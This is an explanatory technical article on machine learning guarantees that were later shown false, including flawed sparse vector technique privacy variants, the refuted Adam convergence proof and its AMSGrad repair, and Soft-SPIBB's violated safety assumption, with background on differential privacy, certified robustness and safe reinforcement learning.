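# Machine learning guarantees that were later shown false, and why they failed

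## What a machine learning guarantee claims and what it depends on

Most claims about machine learning systems rest on tests, in which engineers run a model on a sample of cases and report how often it behaves well. A guarantee is a stronger claim because it covers every input or dataset in a stated class, including those nobody has tried. It rests on a mathematical proof or a computed certificate. Researchers have developed guarantees for the privacy of training data, the stability of a classifier's predictions when its input changes slightly, and the safety of learned controllers. With a valid privacy guarantee, for example, a hospital can publish a model trained on patient records without first guessing which attacks someone will try on it.

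### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) bounds how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a program's outputs. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one record. A randomized program $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $A$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

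Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta is a small allowance for outputs that exceed that limit. Smaller values mean more privacy.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy* define the Laplace density as $\frac{1}{2b} e^{-|x|/b}$. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number with this density to the count and sets the scale $b$ to the sensitivity divided by epsilon, which here is $1/\varepsilon$. If the true counts in two neighboring datasets are $n$ and $n+1$, the densities of any published value $y$ differ by a factor of $\exp\big((|y-n-1| - |y-n|)/b\big)$. The two distances from $y$ differ by at most 1, so the factor is at most $e^{1/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$, and delta is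 zero. With epsilon at 0.5, the scale is 2. A published value of 100 then has density 0.25 if the true count is 100 and about 0.15 if it is 101, a ratio of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$.

The definition also limits how well an attacker can tell from the output whether a given patient is in the data. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as TPR $\le e^{\varepsilon}$ FPR $+\, \delta$, where TPR and FPR are the attacker's true and false positive rates. At epsilon 0.5 and delta zero, an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of absent patients as present can correctly identify at most 1.65% of present ones. At epsilon 8, the same attacker faces almost no limit. A privacy audit can show that a claimed epsilon is false by finding an attack that exceeds the bound for that epsilon.

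A DP guarantee depends on what counts as a difference of one record. Under the add/remove convention, one neighboring dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under substitution, one record replaces another. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Membership* that most DP software reports epsilon for add/remove neighbors, which protects the fact that a person is in the data. The protection is weaker against someone who already knows the person is in the data and wants to learn their diagnosis. A general conversion turns an add/remove guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ into a substitution guarantee of $(2\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$. When Pradhan and colleagues audited trained models, they found more leakage than the add/remove epsilon allows, but no more than the correctly computed substitution epsilon allows.

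Complex private programs depend on two further properties. First, post-processing a private output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the data. Second, privacy losses add up, so two counts released at epsilon 0.5 each are together private at epsilon 1.

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) applies these ideas to training. Ordinary training repeats one step many times: take a batch of examples, compute for each one the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on it grows fastest) and move the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD adds two operations, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out line by line. It clips each example's gradient $g$ by multiplying it by $\min(1, C/\|g\|)$, so that no gradient is longer than $C$. It then sums the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$ over the batch $B$ and adds Gaussian noise, and the parameters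 $\theta$ move by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i \in B} \bar g_i + z\Big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. Clipping is what fixes the sensitivity. One added example moves the sum by at most $C$, and one substituted example by at most $2C$, since the new gradient may point the opposite way. A program known as a privacy accountant then adds up the loss over all training steps and outputs the final epsilon and delta.

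### Certified robustness

Image classifiers often change their answer after a change to the image that no person would notice. A robustness guarantee excludes this around a particular input. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ with radius $r$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le r \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

The certified radius is the size of change to an input $x$ up to which the model's prediction has been shown, by computation, to stay the same. Testing cannot show this, because the ball of that radius around $x$ contains far too many inputs to check.

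One way to get a certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper bound on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Take the margin between the winning score and a competitor, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of that margin. Moving the input by $r$ lowers the margin by at most $L \cdot r$, so the competitor cannot overtake as long as

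$$\text{margin}(x) > L \cdot r.$$

If the scores are 4.0 and 2.5 and $L$ is 3, no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, start instead from a constant for the whole vector of scores. With Euclidean distance, they must then divide by an extra $\sqrt{2}$, because the winning score can fall while another rises. The check needs only one run of the network, but finding $L$ is harder. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid but usually very pessimistic bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which a program can only approximate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that some methods approach it from below and others from above. Only an approximation from above is safe here, because an $L$ that is too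 small can produce certificates for predictions that do flip.

Randomized smoothing avoids computing $L$. It classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the class with the most votes. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the winning class when the majority is large. The certified radius grows with the size of that majority. The method works for any underlying classifier, but it needs many runs per prediction. Because it estimates the vote from a finite sample, its certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The certificate covers only the voting procedure, so it does not protect a user who runs the underlying classifier once, without noise.

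A certifier or verifier is sound if it never issues a false certificate, that is, a certificate for a prediction or model that lacks the property. A verifier is complete if it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that rejects everything is sound. Completeness can require a lot of computation. For networks built from the common ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero, the verification problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount, so no known method is fast on all large networks. Lipschitz checks give up completeness for speed, and they reject many inputs that are in fact robust. These rejections are not errors, because soundness only rules out false certificates.

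### Safety of a learned policy

The third kind of guarantee concerns systems that act. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. For a drone, the state might be its position and speed, and the action might be a velocity command. Wind makes the next state uncertain. A policy is the rule the drone uses to pick its actions, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that yields a high reward.

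A common safety requirement is that the system stays within a safe set $\mathcal{C}$ for a whole episode with high probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it in essentially this form, with $p$ here for the tolerated probability of a violation:

$$\Pr(s_0 \in \mathcal{C}, \, s_1 \in \mathcal{C}, \ldots, s_T \in \mathcal{C}) \ge 1 - p.$$

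Much earlier work instead bounded the expected total cost of unsafe behavior, but the two requirements are not equivalent. Suppose one drone spends ten time steps in danger in one of every hundred flights, and another spends one time step in danger in ten of every hundred. Both spend the same average time in danger, but the second gets into danger on ten times as many flights.

The transition probabilities are usually unknown, and estimating them adds a second probability to the guarantee. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to estimate a set of possible transition rules that contains the true one with, say, 95% confidence. They then build a shield, a component that restricts the policy to choices that are safe enough under every rule in the set. The resulting claim is that, with 95% confidence, the probability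 of staying safe is at least $1-p$. If the samples are misleading and the set excludes the true rule, the $1-p$ bound is not guaranteed.

In their survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish soft constraints, which come with no formal guarantee, probabilistic guarantees, and hard guarantees, under which the agent never takes an unsafe action. Hard guarantees need a model that covers all the possible safety-relevant behavior of the real system. According to the survey, methods that provide hard guarantees are inapplicable where no such model exists.

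"Safe" also has a more modest meaning in safe policy improvement, where a program learns a new policy from recordings of an old one. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy's expected reward is at least the old policy's minus a margin $\zeta$. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives this as a formula. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives gas turbine control as a setting where learning from recordings avoids risky trials on the machine. If the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be too, even when the guarantee holds.

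### Floating point

The formulas above are about real numbers, but computers mostly use floating point, which stores a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Double precision has 53 such digits, so between $2^{53}$ (9,007,199,254,740,992) and $2^{54}$ it can store only the even whole numbers. $2^{53} + 1$ lies exactly halfway between two storable numbers, and the usual tie-breaking rule rounds it back to $2^{53}$. A program that adds 1 to $2^{53}$ a million times therefore still ends with $2^{53}$, although adding a million in a single step gives the right answer.

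Neural networks usually run with fewer digits than this. The rounding errors are mostly tiny, but a proof about real numbers does not cover them. For the Lipschitz check, Murray observes that rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the network as the computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant.

### From theorem to running system

A published epsilon or certified radius depends on several steps. Someone chooses a definition, proves a theorem about it and states the conditions under which the theorem holds. Someone, often a different person, designs an algorithm intended to meet those conditions, writes code for it and runs the code in computer arithmetic, and then someone reports a number. A mistake at any of these steps can break the guarantee, and the proof does not cover most of them.

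A privacy guarantee can be true but use the wrong definition, as when a company that wants to protect its customers' diagnoses reports an add/remove epsilon. The algorithm that people analyze may also differ from the one they run. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that many privacy analyses cover only the noisy sum of gradients, although the training programs then divide that sum by a batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless post-processing, but a divisor that depends on how many records the dataset or the batch contains carries information about the data.

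The code is also separate from the theory it implements. Murray checked the theory of a new certifier in Rocq, a program that verifies proofs step by step, but the experiments used a separate Python program that the proof does not cover. In privacy software, Cebere and colleagues list wrong sensitivity calculations, hidden dependence on the data, mistakes in tracking the privacy budget, insecure random numbers and floating-point flaws as known sources of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the problem common enough to warn practitioners about it. In its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) call the pitfalls of putting the mathematics into practice "privacy hazards".

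### Three ways to fail

The cases in the following sections come down to three failures, and the noisy patient count can illustrate all of them.

The theorem may be false. Suppose someone publishes a flawed proof that noise of scale $1/(2\varepsilon)$ is enough for a count. Then even a program that implements the theorem correctly will have twice the stated epsilon.

The theorem may be true even if its conditions do not hold in practice. The proof for the count assumes that each patient has one record. If the hospital stores one record per visit and counts visits, a patient with ten visits can change the result by 10, and the real epsilon for that patient is 5 instead of 0.5. The guarantee could still hold at another hospital that uses the same theorem and code but stores one record per patient.

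A guarantee can also fail because the program does not do what the theorem describes. A programmer who passes an epsilon of 0.5 to a function that expects the noise scale gets a scale of 0.5 instead of 2, and a real epsilon of 2. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) found that Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method with a claimed epsilon of 0.21, had an epsilon above 2.79 because its code added too little noise. Rounding can also make a guarantee false, even when the programmer copies the algorithm correctly line by line.

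These kinds of failure sometimes overlap. For example, one could treat "the computer uses real numbers" as a condition of the theorem, and rounding as a violation of it. The distinction is still useful because each kind of failure needs a different repair: a new proof, a restriction on where people may use the method, or a corrected program.

A system can perform badly even when its guarantee holds. A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same for all nearby images, not that the prediction is correct. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate means that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Some guarantees also allow for occasional failures. One crash does not refute a safety guarantee that tolerates one crash in a hundred flights, but a robustness certificate that claims certainty is false if the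 classifier assigns a different class to even one nearby image. Researchers also make no false claim when they disclose that their experiments did not meet a theorem's assumptions. Mestres and colleagues tested their method on a humanoid robot and a drone, and they write that the experiments did not satisfy some of the theory's assumptions, including the required number of trial runs per update. Their theorem may well be true, but it does not certify those two robots.

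## Wrong proofs: the sparse vector technique and the Adam optimizer

Some guarantees fail because the theorem itself is false. This happened to several versions of the sparse vector technique, a privacy algorithm, that were published between 2010 and 2015. It also happened to a convergence theorem for Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. In both cases, other researchers built on the result before anyone published a counterexample.

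### How the sparse vector technique works

Privacy losses add up, so a program that answers many questions about the same data must add a lot of noise to each answer. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 10,000 diagnosis codes apply to more than 1,000 of its patients, and it allows a total epsilon of 1. If it publishes every count with Laplace noise, each count gets an epsilon of 0.0001 and noise of scale 10,000, so the hospital can't reliably tell which counts exceed 1,000. A tighter calculation of the total loss helps somewhat, but according to *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), the loss from $k$ answers still grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$.

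The sparse vector technique, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2009, reports only whether each count is above or below the threshold, not the count itself. In exchange, the "below" answers add nothing to the privacy loss. In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) prove that the following version is private. Let $\Delta$ be the sensitivity of each question, $c$ the number of "above" answers allowed, and $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

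1. Add Laplace noise of scale $\Delta/\varepsilon_1$ to the threshold, once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add fresh Laplace noise of scale $2c\Delta/\varepsilon_2$ to the true answer.
3. Output "above" if the noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
4. Stop after $c$ "above" answers.

If the hospital expects about ten common codes, it can set $c$ to 10 and split epsilon evenly. The threshold then gets noise of scale 2 and each count gets noise of scale 40, whether there are 10,000 codes or a million.

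The proof compares a run on dataset $D$ with a run on its neighbor $D'$ in which the noisy threshold is higher by $\Delta$. No answer differs by more than $\Delta$ between the datasets, so the higher threshold makes every "below" at least as likely on $D'$ as on $D$. This one shift covers all the "below" answers and contributes a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ to the bound, because that is how much the density of the threshold noise can change over a distance $\Delta$. But the shift makes "above" answers less likely. The threshold is higher by $\Delta$ and the true answer may be lower by $\Delta$, so the noise on that answer may need to be $2\Delta$ larger. This contributes a factor of $e^{\varepsilon_2/c}$ per "above" answer, and at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$ for all $c$ of them. The proof therefore needs both the noise on each answer and the limit on "above" answers.

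### The faulty variants

Lyu and colleagues compared six published versions, including their own. Four of them changed a part that the proof needs.

Roth's 2011 lecture notes, which generalized algorithms from earlier theory papers, released the noisy count itself whenever it was above the threshold. The query noise was also half as large as it should have been, but that alone would only have raised epsilon to $1.5\varepsilon$. Releasing the count does far more damage because it reveals information about the threshold, which must stay secret for the "below" answers to use none of the privacy budget. A released value of 1,012, for example, shows that the threshold is no higher than 1,012. Lyu and colleagues give an example with $m$ "below" answers followed by one released number, in which the probabilities of that output on two neighboring datasets differ by a factor of $e^{(m-1)\varepsilon/2}$.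 With a claimed epsilon of 1 and 21 "below" answers, that factor is about 22,000, where the guarantee allows 2.7. Drawing fresh noise for the released number and counting its release separately against the privacy budget fixes the problem.

Lee and Clifton (2014) used the technique to find sets of items that often occur together in a database. They left the factor $c$ out of the query noise, so the true epsilon grows with the number of "above" answers. Lyu and colleagues put it at $\frac{1+3c}{4}\varepsilon$ for the counts in this application. Lee and Clifton let $c$ range from 50 to 400, so a claimed epsilon of 0.1 is actually about 3.8 when $c = 50$ and about 30 when $c = 400$.

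Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2015) wanted to publish synthetic data. They noticed that Lee and Clifton's proof never used the limit on "above" answers, and dropped the limit. In *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning*, Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2014) also removed the noise on the answers and compared exact scores with a noisy threshold. They used this method to choose features for a classifier, and presented the fact that the guarantee did not depend on the number of questions as an advantage.

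| Version | Change from the correct algorithm | Claimed epsilon | True epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's lecture notes, 2011 | Releases the noisy count; half the query noise | $\varepsilon$ | No finite value |
| Lee and Clifton, 2014 | Query noise does not grow with $c$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{1+6c}{4}\varepsilon$; $\frac{1+3c}{4}\varepsilon$ for counts |
| Stoddard and colleagues, 2014 | No query noise, no limit on "above" | $\varepsilon$ | No finite value |
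| Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015 | Query noise does not grow; no limit on "above" | $\varepsilon$ | No finite value |
| Dwork and Roth's textbook, 2014 | Redraws a larger threshold noise after each "above" | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2016 | None | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

### A counterexample and the invalid step

Two questions with a threshold of 0 are enough to refute the version without query noise. On $D$ the true answers are 0 and 1, and on $D'$ they are 1 and 0. For example, $D$ could contain one patient, who has the second of two diseases, and $D'$ could replace that patient with one who has the first. Consider the output "below, above".

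If the claimed epsilon is 1, the threshold noise has scale 2. On $D$, the output "below, above" occurs whenever the noisy threshold is between 0 and 1, which has probability $\frac12(1 - e^{-1/2}) \approx 0.197$. On $D'$, the noisy threshold would have to be both above 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. An observer who sees this output can therefore rule out $D'$, which violates epsilon-differential privacy for every finite epsilon.

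The published proof treated the two kinds of answers separately. It bounded the probability of all the "below" answers by shifting the threshold up, bounded the probability of all the "above" answers by shifting it down, and multiplied the two bounds. Write $p(z)$ for the density of the threshold noise, and $f(z)$ and $g(z)$ for the probabilities of the "below" and "above" answers when that noise equals $z$. The multiplication is valid only if

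$$\int p(z) f(z) g(z)\, dz = \int p(z) f(z)\, dz \cdot \int p(z) g(z)\, dz.$$

This is false in general, because all the answers share one noisy threshold. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.348 on $D$ and 0.152 on $D'$. These differ by a factor of 2.3, below the permitted 2.7, so the proof appears to work, but the true probabilities are 0.197 on $D$ and 0 on $D'$.

In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (August 2015), Chen and Machanavajjhala published this counterexample and identified the faulty step. Both had co-authored the false theorem the year before. They also measured how much the version without query noise leaks. With a nominal epsilon of 1, they recovered the exact values of 80% to 99% of the counts in four real datasets. For counts from 0 to 5, which are the most likely to identify individuals, they recovered at least 96% even at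 a nominal epsilon of 0.1.

Their refutation also contained a mistake. For variants that do add some noise to the answers, they argued that the ratio of probabilities grows like $\kappa^t$ as the number of questions $t$ increases, with $\kappa$ above 1. But $\kappa$ depends on $t$ and shrinks as $t$ grows, so the ratio need not grow without limit. Lyu and colleagues noticed this in March 2016, when they found that the same argument would also "refute" the version they had just proved private. The conclusion was still right. *PrivTree* (Zhang, Xiao and Xie, 2016) had independently shown in January 2016 that without a limit on "above" answers the noise must grow in proportion to the number of questions, and Lyu and colleagues gave a new counterexample.

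The theory papers behind Roth's notes could switch to a correct version without changing their main results. But the three applied papers from 2014 and 2015 had claimed better accuracy at the same epsilon, and their methods become much less accurate with the proper noise, so Lyu and colleagues consider their results invalid. When all the questions are known in advance, Lyu and colleagues recommend using the exponential mechanism instead, which picks items at random but strongly favors high scores. Researchers have since written programs that find counterexamples to the faulty variants, and others that check a proof of a correct one, including those in *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024).

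### Adam's regret bound

Adam is a variant of the gradient steps described in the previous section. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the squared gradient. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant in the denominator, the rule is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

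Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives parameters with small gradients relatively larger steps. The suggested settings are 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$.

The guarantee concerns regret. At each step $t$ the algorithm picks parameters $\theta_t$ and then incurs a loss $f_t(\theta_t)$. Its regret $R(T)$ is the total loss over $T$ steps minus the total loss of the best fixed choice $\theta^*$. Kingma and Ba's theorem covers convex (bowl-shaped or flat) losses with bounded gradients, a step size that shrinks as $\alpha/\sqrt{t}$, and a $\beta_1$ that decays by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. It states that

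$$R(T) \le K_1 \sqrt{T} \sum_i \sqrt{\hat v_{T,i}} + K_2 \sum_i \|g_{1:T,i}\|_2 + K_3,$$

where the sums run over the $d$ parameters and the constants are

$$K_1 = \frac{D^2}{2\alpha(1-\beta_1)}, \qquad K_2 = \frac{\alpha G_\infty}{(1-\gamma)^2 \sqrt{1-\beta_2}} \cdot \frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}, \qquad K_3 = \frac{d \, G_\infty D_\infty^2}{2\alpha(1-\lambda)^2} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}{1-\beta_1}.$$

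$D$ and $D_\infty$ limit the distance between parameter settings, $G_\infty$ limits the gradients, $\hat v$ is $v$ with the early-step correction, and $g_{1:T,i}$ lists all the gradients of parameter $i$. The value $\gamma = \beta_1^2/\sqrt{\beta_2}$ must be below 1. The first two terms grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and the third is constant. The average regret $R(T)/T$ therefore goes to zero, so in the long run Adam does as well as the best fixed choice.

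### The one-parameter counterexample

A team at Google refuted the theorem in 2018. The counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, revised 2019) has a single parameter $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The loss is $Cx$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two, with $C$ greater than 2. The losses over three steps add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best choice is $x = -1$. Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, which the theorem permits, and proved that Adam returns to $x = 1$, the worst point, after every three-step cycle.

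With $C = 3$, $\beta_2$ is 0.1. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to $-3$, $+1$ and $+1$, so it drifts toward $-1$, the correct direction. Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v_t}$, which is about 2.86 for the large gradient but only 1.31 and 1.04 for the two small ones that follow. Its steps are therefore proportional to $-1.05$, $+0.76$ and $+0.97$, which add up to $+0.68$, in the wrong direction. The large gradient increases its own divisor, but its contribution to $v_t$ has mostly decayed by the time Adam processes the small gradients. The regret grows by at least $2C - 4 = 2$ every three steps, so the average regret never goes to zero.

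The proof had failed at a sum containing the terms

$$(x_t - x^*)^2 \left( \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\alpha_{t-1}} \right),$$

where $x^*$ is the best choice. Kingma and Ba replaced every squared distance with its largest possible value, after which almost everything in the sum cancels. That replacement gives an upper bound only if the brackets are never negative, or in other words if the effective step size $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ never increases. Plain gradient descent satisfies this condition, but Adam need not. In the example with $C = 3$, $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ falls from $5.73/\alpha$ at step 4 to $2.93/\alpha$ at step 5.

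Changing Adam's settings does not make the theorem true, because Reddi and colleagues constructed a convex problem on which Adam fails for every fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. In their experiment with the more usual settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the loss was $1010x$ once every 101 steps and $-10x$ otherwise, and Adam again went to the worst point.

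### The gap in the repair

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a modified algorithm that divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far. The effective step size then never increases, and the brackets stay nonnegative. They published a regret bound for AMSGrad with a proof modeled on Kingma and Ba's.

*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Phuong and Phong, April 7, 2019) reported a gap in that proof too. The theorem lets $\beta_1$ change over time, so the sum contains a factor $1/(1-\beta_{1,t})$ that differs from step to step. Reddi and colleagues replaced it with the constant $1/(1-\beta_1)$, which is at least as large. But the factor multiplies $(x_t - x^*)^2 - (x_{t+1} - x^*)^2$, which is negative whenever a step leads away from the best choice, and enlarging the factor then lowers the sum. Phuong and Phong showed this with the $1010x$ problem. AMSGrad's first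 step moves $x$ from 1 to 0.99684, and its second moves it back up to 0.99706, so the difference for the second step is about $-0.0009$. They found the same oversight in Kingma and Ba's original proof and in three other papers.

This time the proof could be repaired without changing the algorithm. Phuong and Phong proved new bounds for two common ways of decreasing $\beta_1$ and proposed a modified algorithm, AdamX, for the general case. On April 19, twelve days after their paper appeared, Reddi and colleagues posted a revised proof that avoids the gap and adds a factor of $2/(1-\beta_1)$ missing from the original regret bound. The factor is 20 when $\beta_1$ is 0.9, but it does not change how the bound grows with $T$.

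### When unmodified Adam converges

The 2018 counterexamples fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that each pair of settings needs a different problem. For $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the conditions in Reddi and colleagues' general proof require a gradient more than 42,000 times the usual size that arrives once in as many steps. Those conditions are stricter than necessary, since Adam already failed in their experiment at a ratio of 101, but they show how much the problem can depend on the settings. Engineers usually start with a problem and then adjust the settings, and the 2022 paper proves that unmodified Adam can converge in that situation. Reddi and colleagues had suggested that avoiding bad behavior would typically require tuning the settings separately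 for each parameter, but according to *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), this is unnecessary.

*How to Set $\beta_1, \beta_2$ in Adam* (2025) instead bounds a discounted regret, in which older losses count for less, for every $\beta_1 \le \sqrt{\beta_2}$. Adam still fails to converge to the true minimum on some simple problems. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) cites a theorem by Dereich, Do and colleagues that, for a class of noisy quadratic problems, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

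### Different consequences

Adam's users lost little when its theorem was shown false. The theorem had never covered their main application, neural networks, because the losses of neural networks are not convex, and Kingma and Ba had said so. They recommended Adam for neural networks because it did well in experiments, and engineers can see on every training run whether the loss is going down. AMSGrad has the better guarantee, but *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* notes that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

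A hospital that used a faulty sparse vector variant would have had no such check. Its results would have looked better than those of a correct version because they contained less noise. The theorem would have been its only reason to believe that patients were protected, and the hospital could not have withdrawn answers it had already released, even after a correct proof was published.

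## Safe reinforcement learning and control: safety claims that did not hold

People who rely on a safety guarantee for a learned controller often can't check it by experiment, because failures may be rare and provoking one may be dangerous. At least three published guarantees of this kind did not hold as claimed. They covered policies learned from recorded data, controllers for systems with random disturbances, and policies meant to work in several possible environments.

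### Soft-SPIBB and its assumption

Safe policy improvement must guarantee that a new policy is probably not much worse than the old one, even when the recorded data contain few examples of some actions. If an operator opened a valve twice at full load and output rose both times, a program that takes the data at face value will always open the valve at full load, even though both rises could have been luck.

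A family of algorithms called SPIBB handles this with a cutoff. If the data contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy keeps the old probability of that action. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cutoff with a budget. Their Soft-SPIBB algorithms let the new policy $\pi$ differ from the old policy $\pi_b$ in a state $s$ as long as

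$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,|\pi(a|s) - \pi_b(a|s)| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the budget and $e(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about what happens after action $a$. The uncertainty shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ when the number of recorded examples $N$ grows. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.06. Between two well-tested actions with an uncertainty of 0.1 each, the algorithm may shift up to 30 percentage points of probability. If one of them has an uncertainty of 0.5 instead, it may shift only 10.

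The safety theorem for these algorithms depends on a condition that Nadjahi and colleagues call Assumption 1. It requires a constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s',a'} P(s'|s,a)\,\pi_b(a'|s')\,e(s',a') \le \kappa\, e(s,a).$$

Here $P$ gives the true transition probabilities and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. In words, the expected uncertainty at the next step is at most $\kappa$ times the current uncertainty. The proof needs this because an error in the predicted value of an action includes the discounted errors of all later steps. If uncertainty grows by a factor of at most $\kappa$ per step and discounting shrinks it by $\gamma$, the errors add up to at most a multiple of

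$$1 + \kappa\gamma + (\kappa\gamma)^2 + \ldots = \frac{1}{1-\kappa\gamma},$$

which is finite only if $\kappa\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $\kappa$ must be below 1.053, so the uncertainty may grow by only about 5% per step.

Scholl and colleagues showed that very simple problems violate this condition. Their example has a first state with a single action, which leads with equal probability to one of $n$ end states. The recorded visits to the first state therefore divide among the end states, and the program has less data about each of them. If the recordings contain $N$ visits to the first state and $N_i$ to end state $i$, then

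$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}} \ge \sqrt{n} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The average uncertainty thus grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt{n}$. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, the assumption allows an increase of 5%. If 100 visits split evenly between two end states, the uncertainty is proportional to 0.1 in the first state and 0.141 in each end state, an increase of 41%. If they split 80 to 20, the average over the end states rises to 0.168. With two end states, the assumption fails for every $\gamma$ above 0.707, and with a large enough $n$ it fails for any smaller $\gamma$.

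Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used as a benchmark, since it might still hold on problems that were not built to break it. In these problems, each action has four possible next states. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of old policy and dataset that satisfied the assumption for every state and action. Their own experiments on this benchmark use a discount factor of 0.95.

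Scholl and colleagues refuted the claim in the 2019 paper's abstract that the method is "provably-safe". The theorem still stands, because it only states what follows if Assumption 1 holds, and the wording in the paper's introduction is more careful, with guarantees "under some assumptions". Soft-SPIBB no longer has a proof of safety, but nobody has shown that it is less safe in practice. The counterexample has only one available action, so the new policy cannot differ from the old one. In experiments, Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than the repaired algorithm, including on average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

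Scholl and colleagues note that the claim had already been repeated in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, which shares two authors with the original paper, and in Edouard Leurent's 2020 doctoral thesis on planning for self-driving cars.

### The repair and the data it needs

The repaired algorithm, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, adds a requirement. In every state, the new policy's actions must be at least as good on average as the old policy's. The program judges this by the returns, or discounted total rewards, that followed each action in the recordings. The proof then splits the difference between the two policies into an estimate and an estimation error. The new requirement keeps the estimate from being negative, and the budget limits the error at each step. Because the discounted steps have a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the new policy's expected return satisfies

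$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi_b}(s) \ge -\frac{\tau\, G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

in every state with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ bounds the size of any return and $\delta$ is a failure probability that the user chooses.

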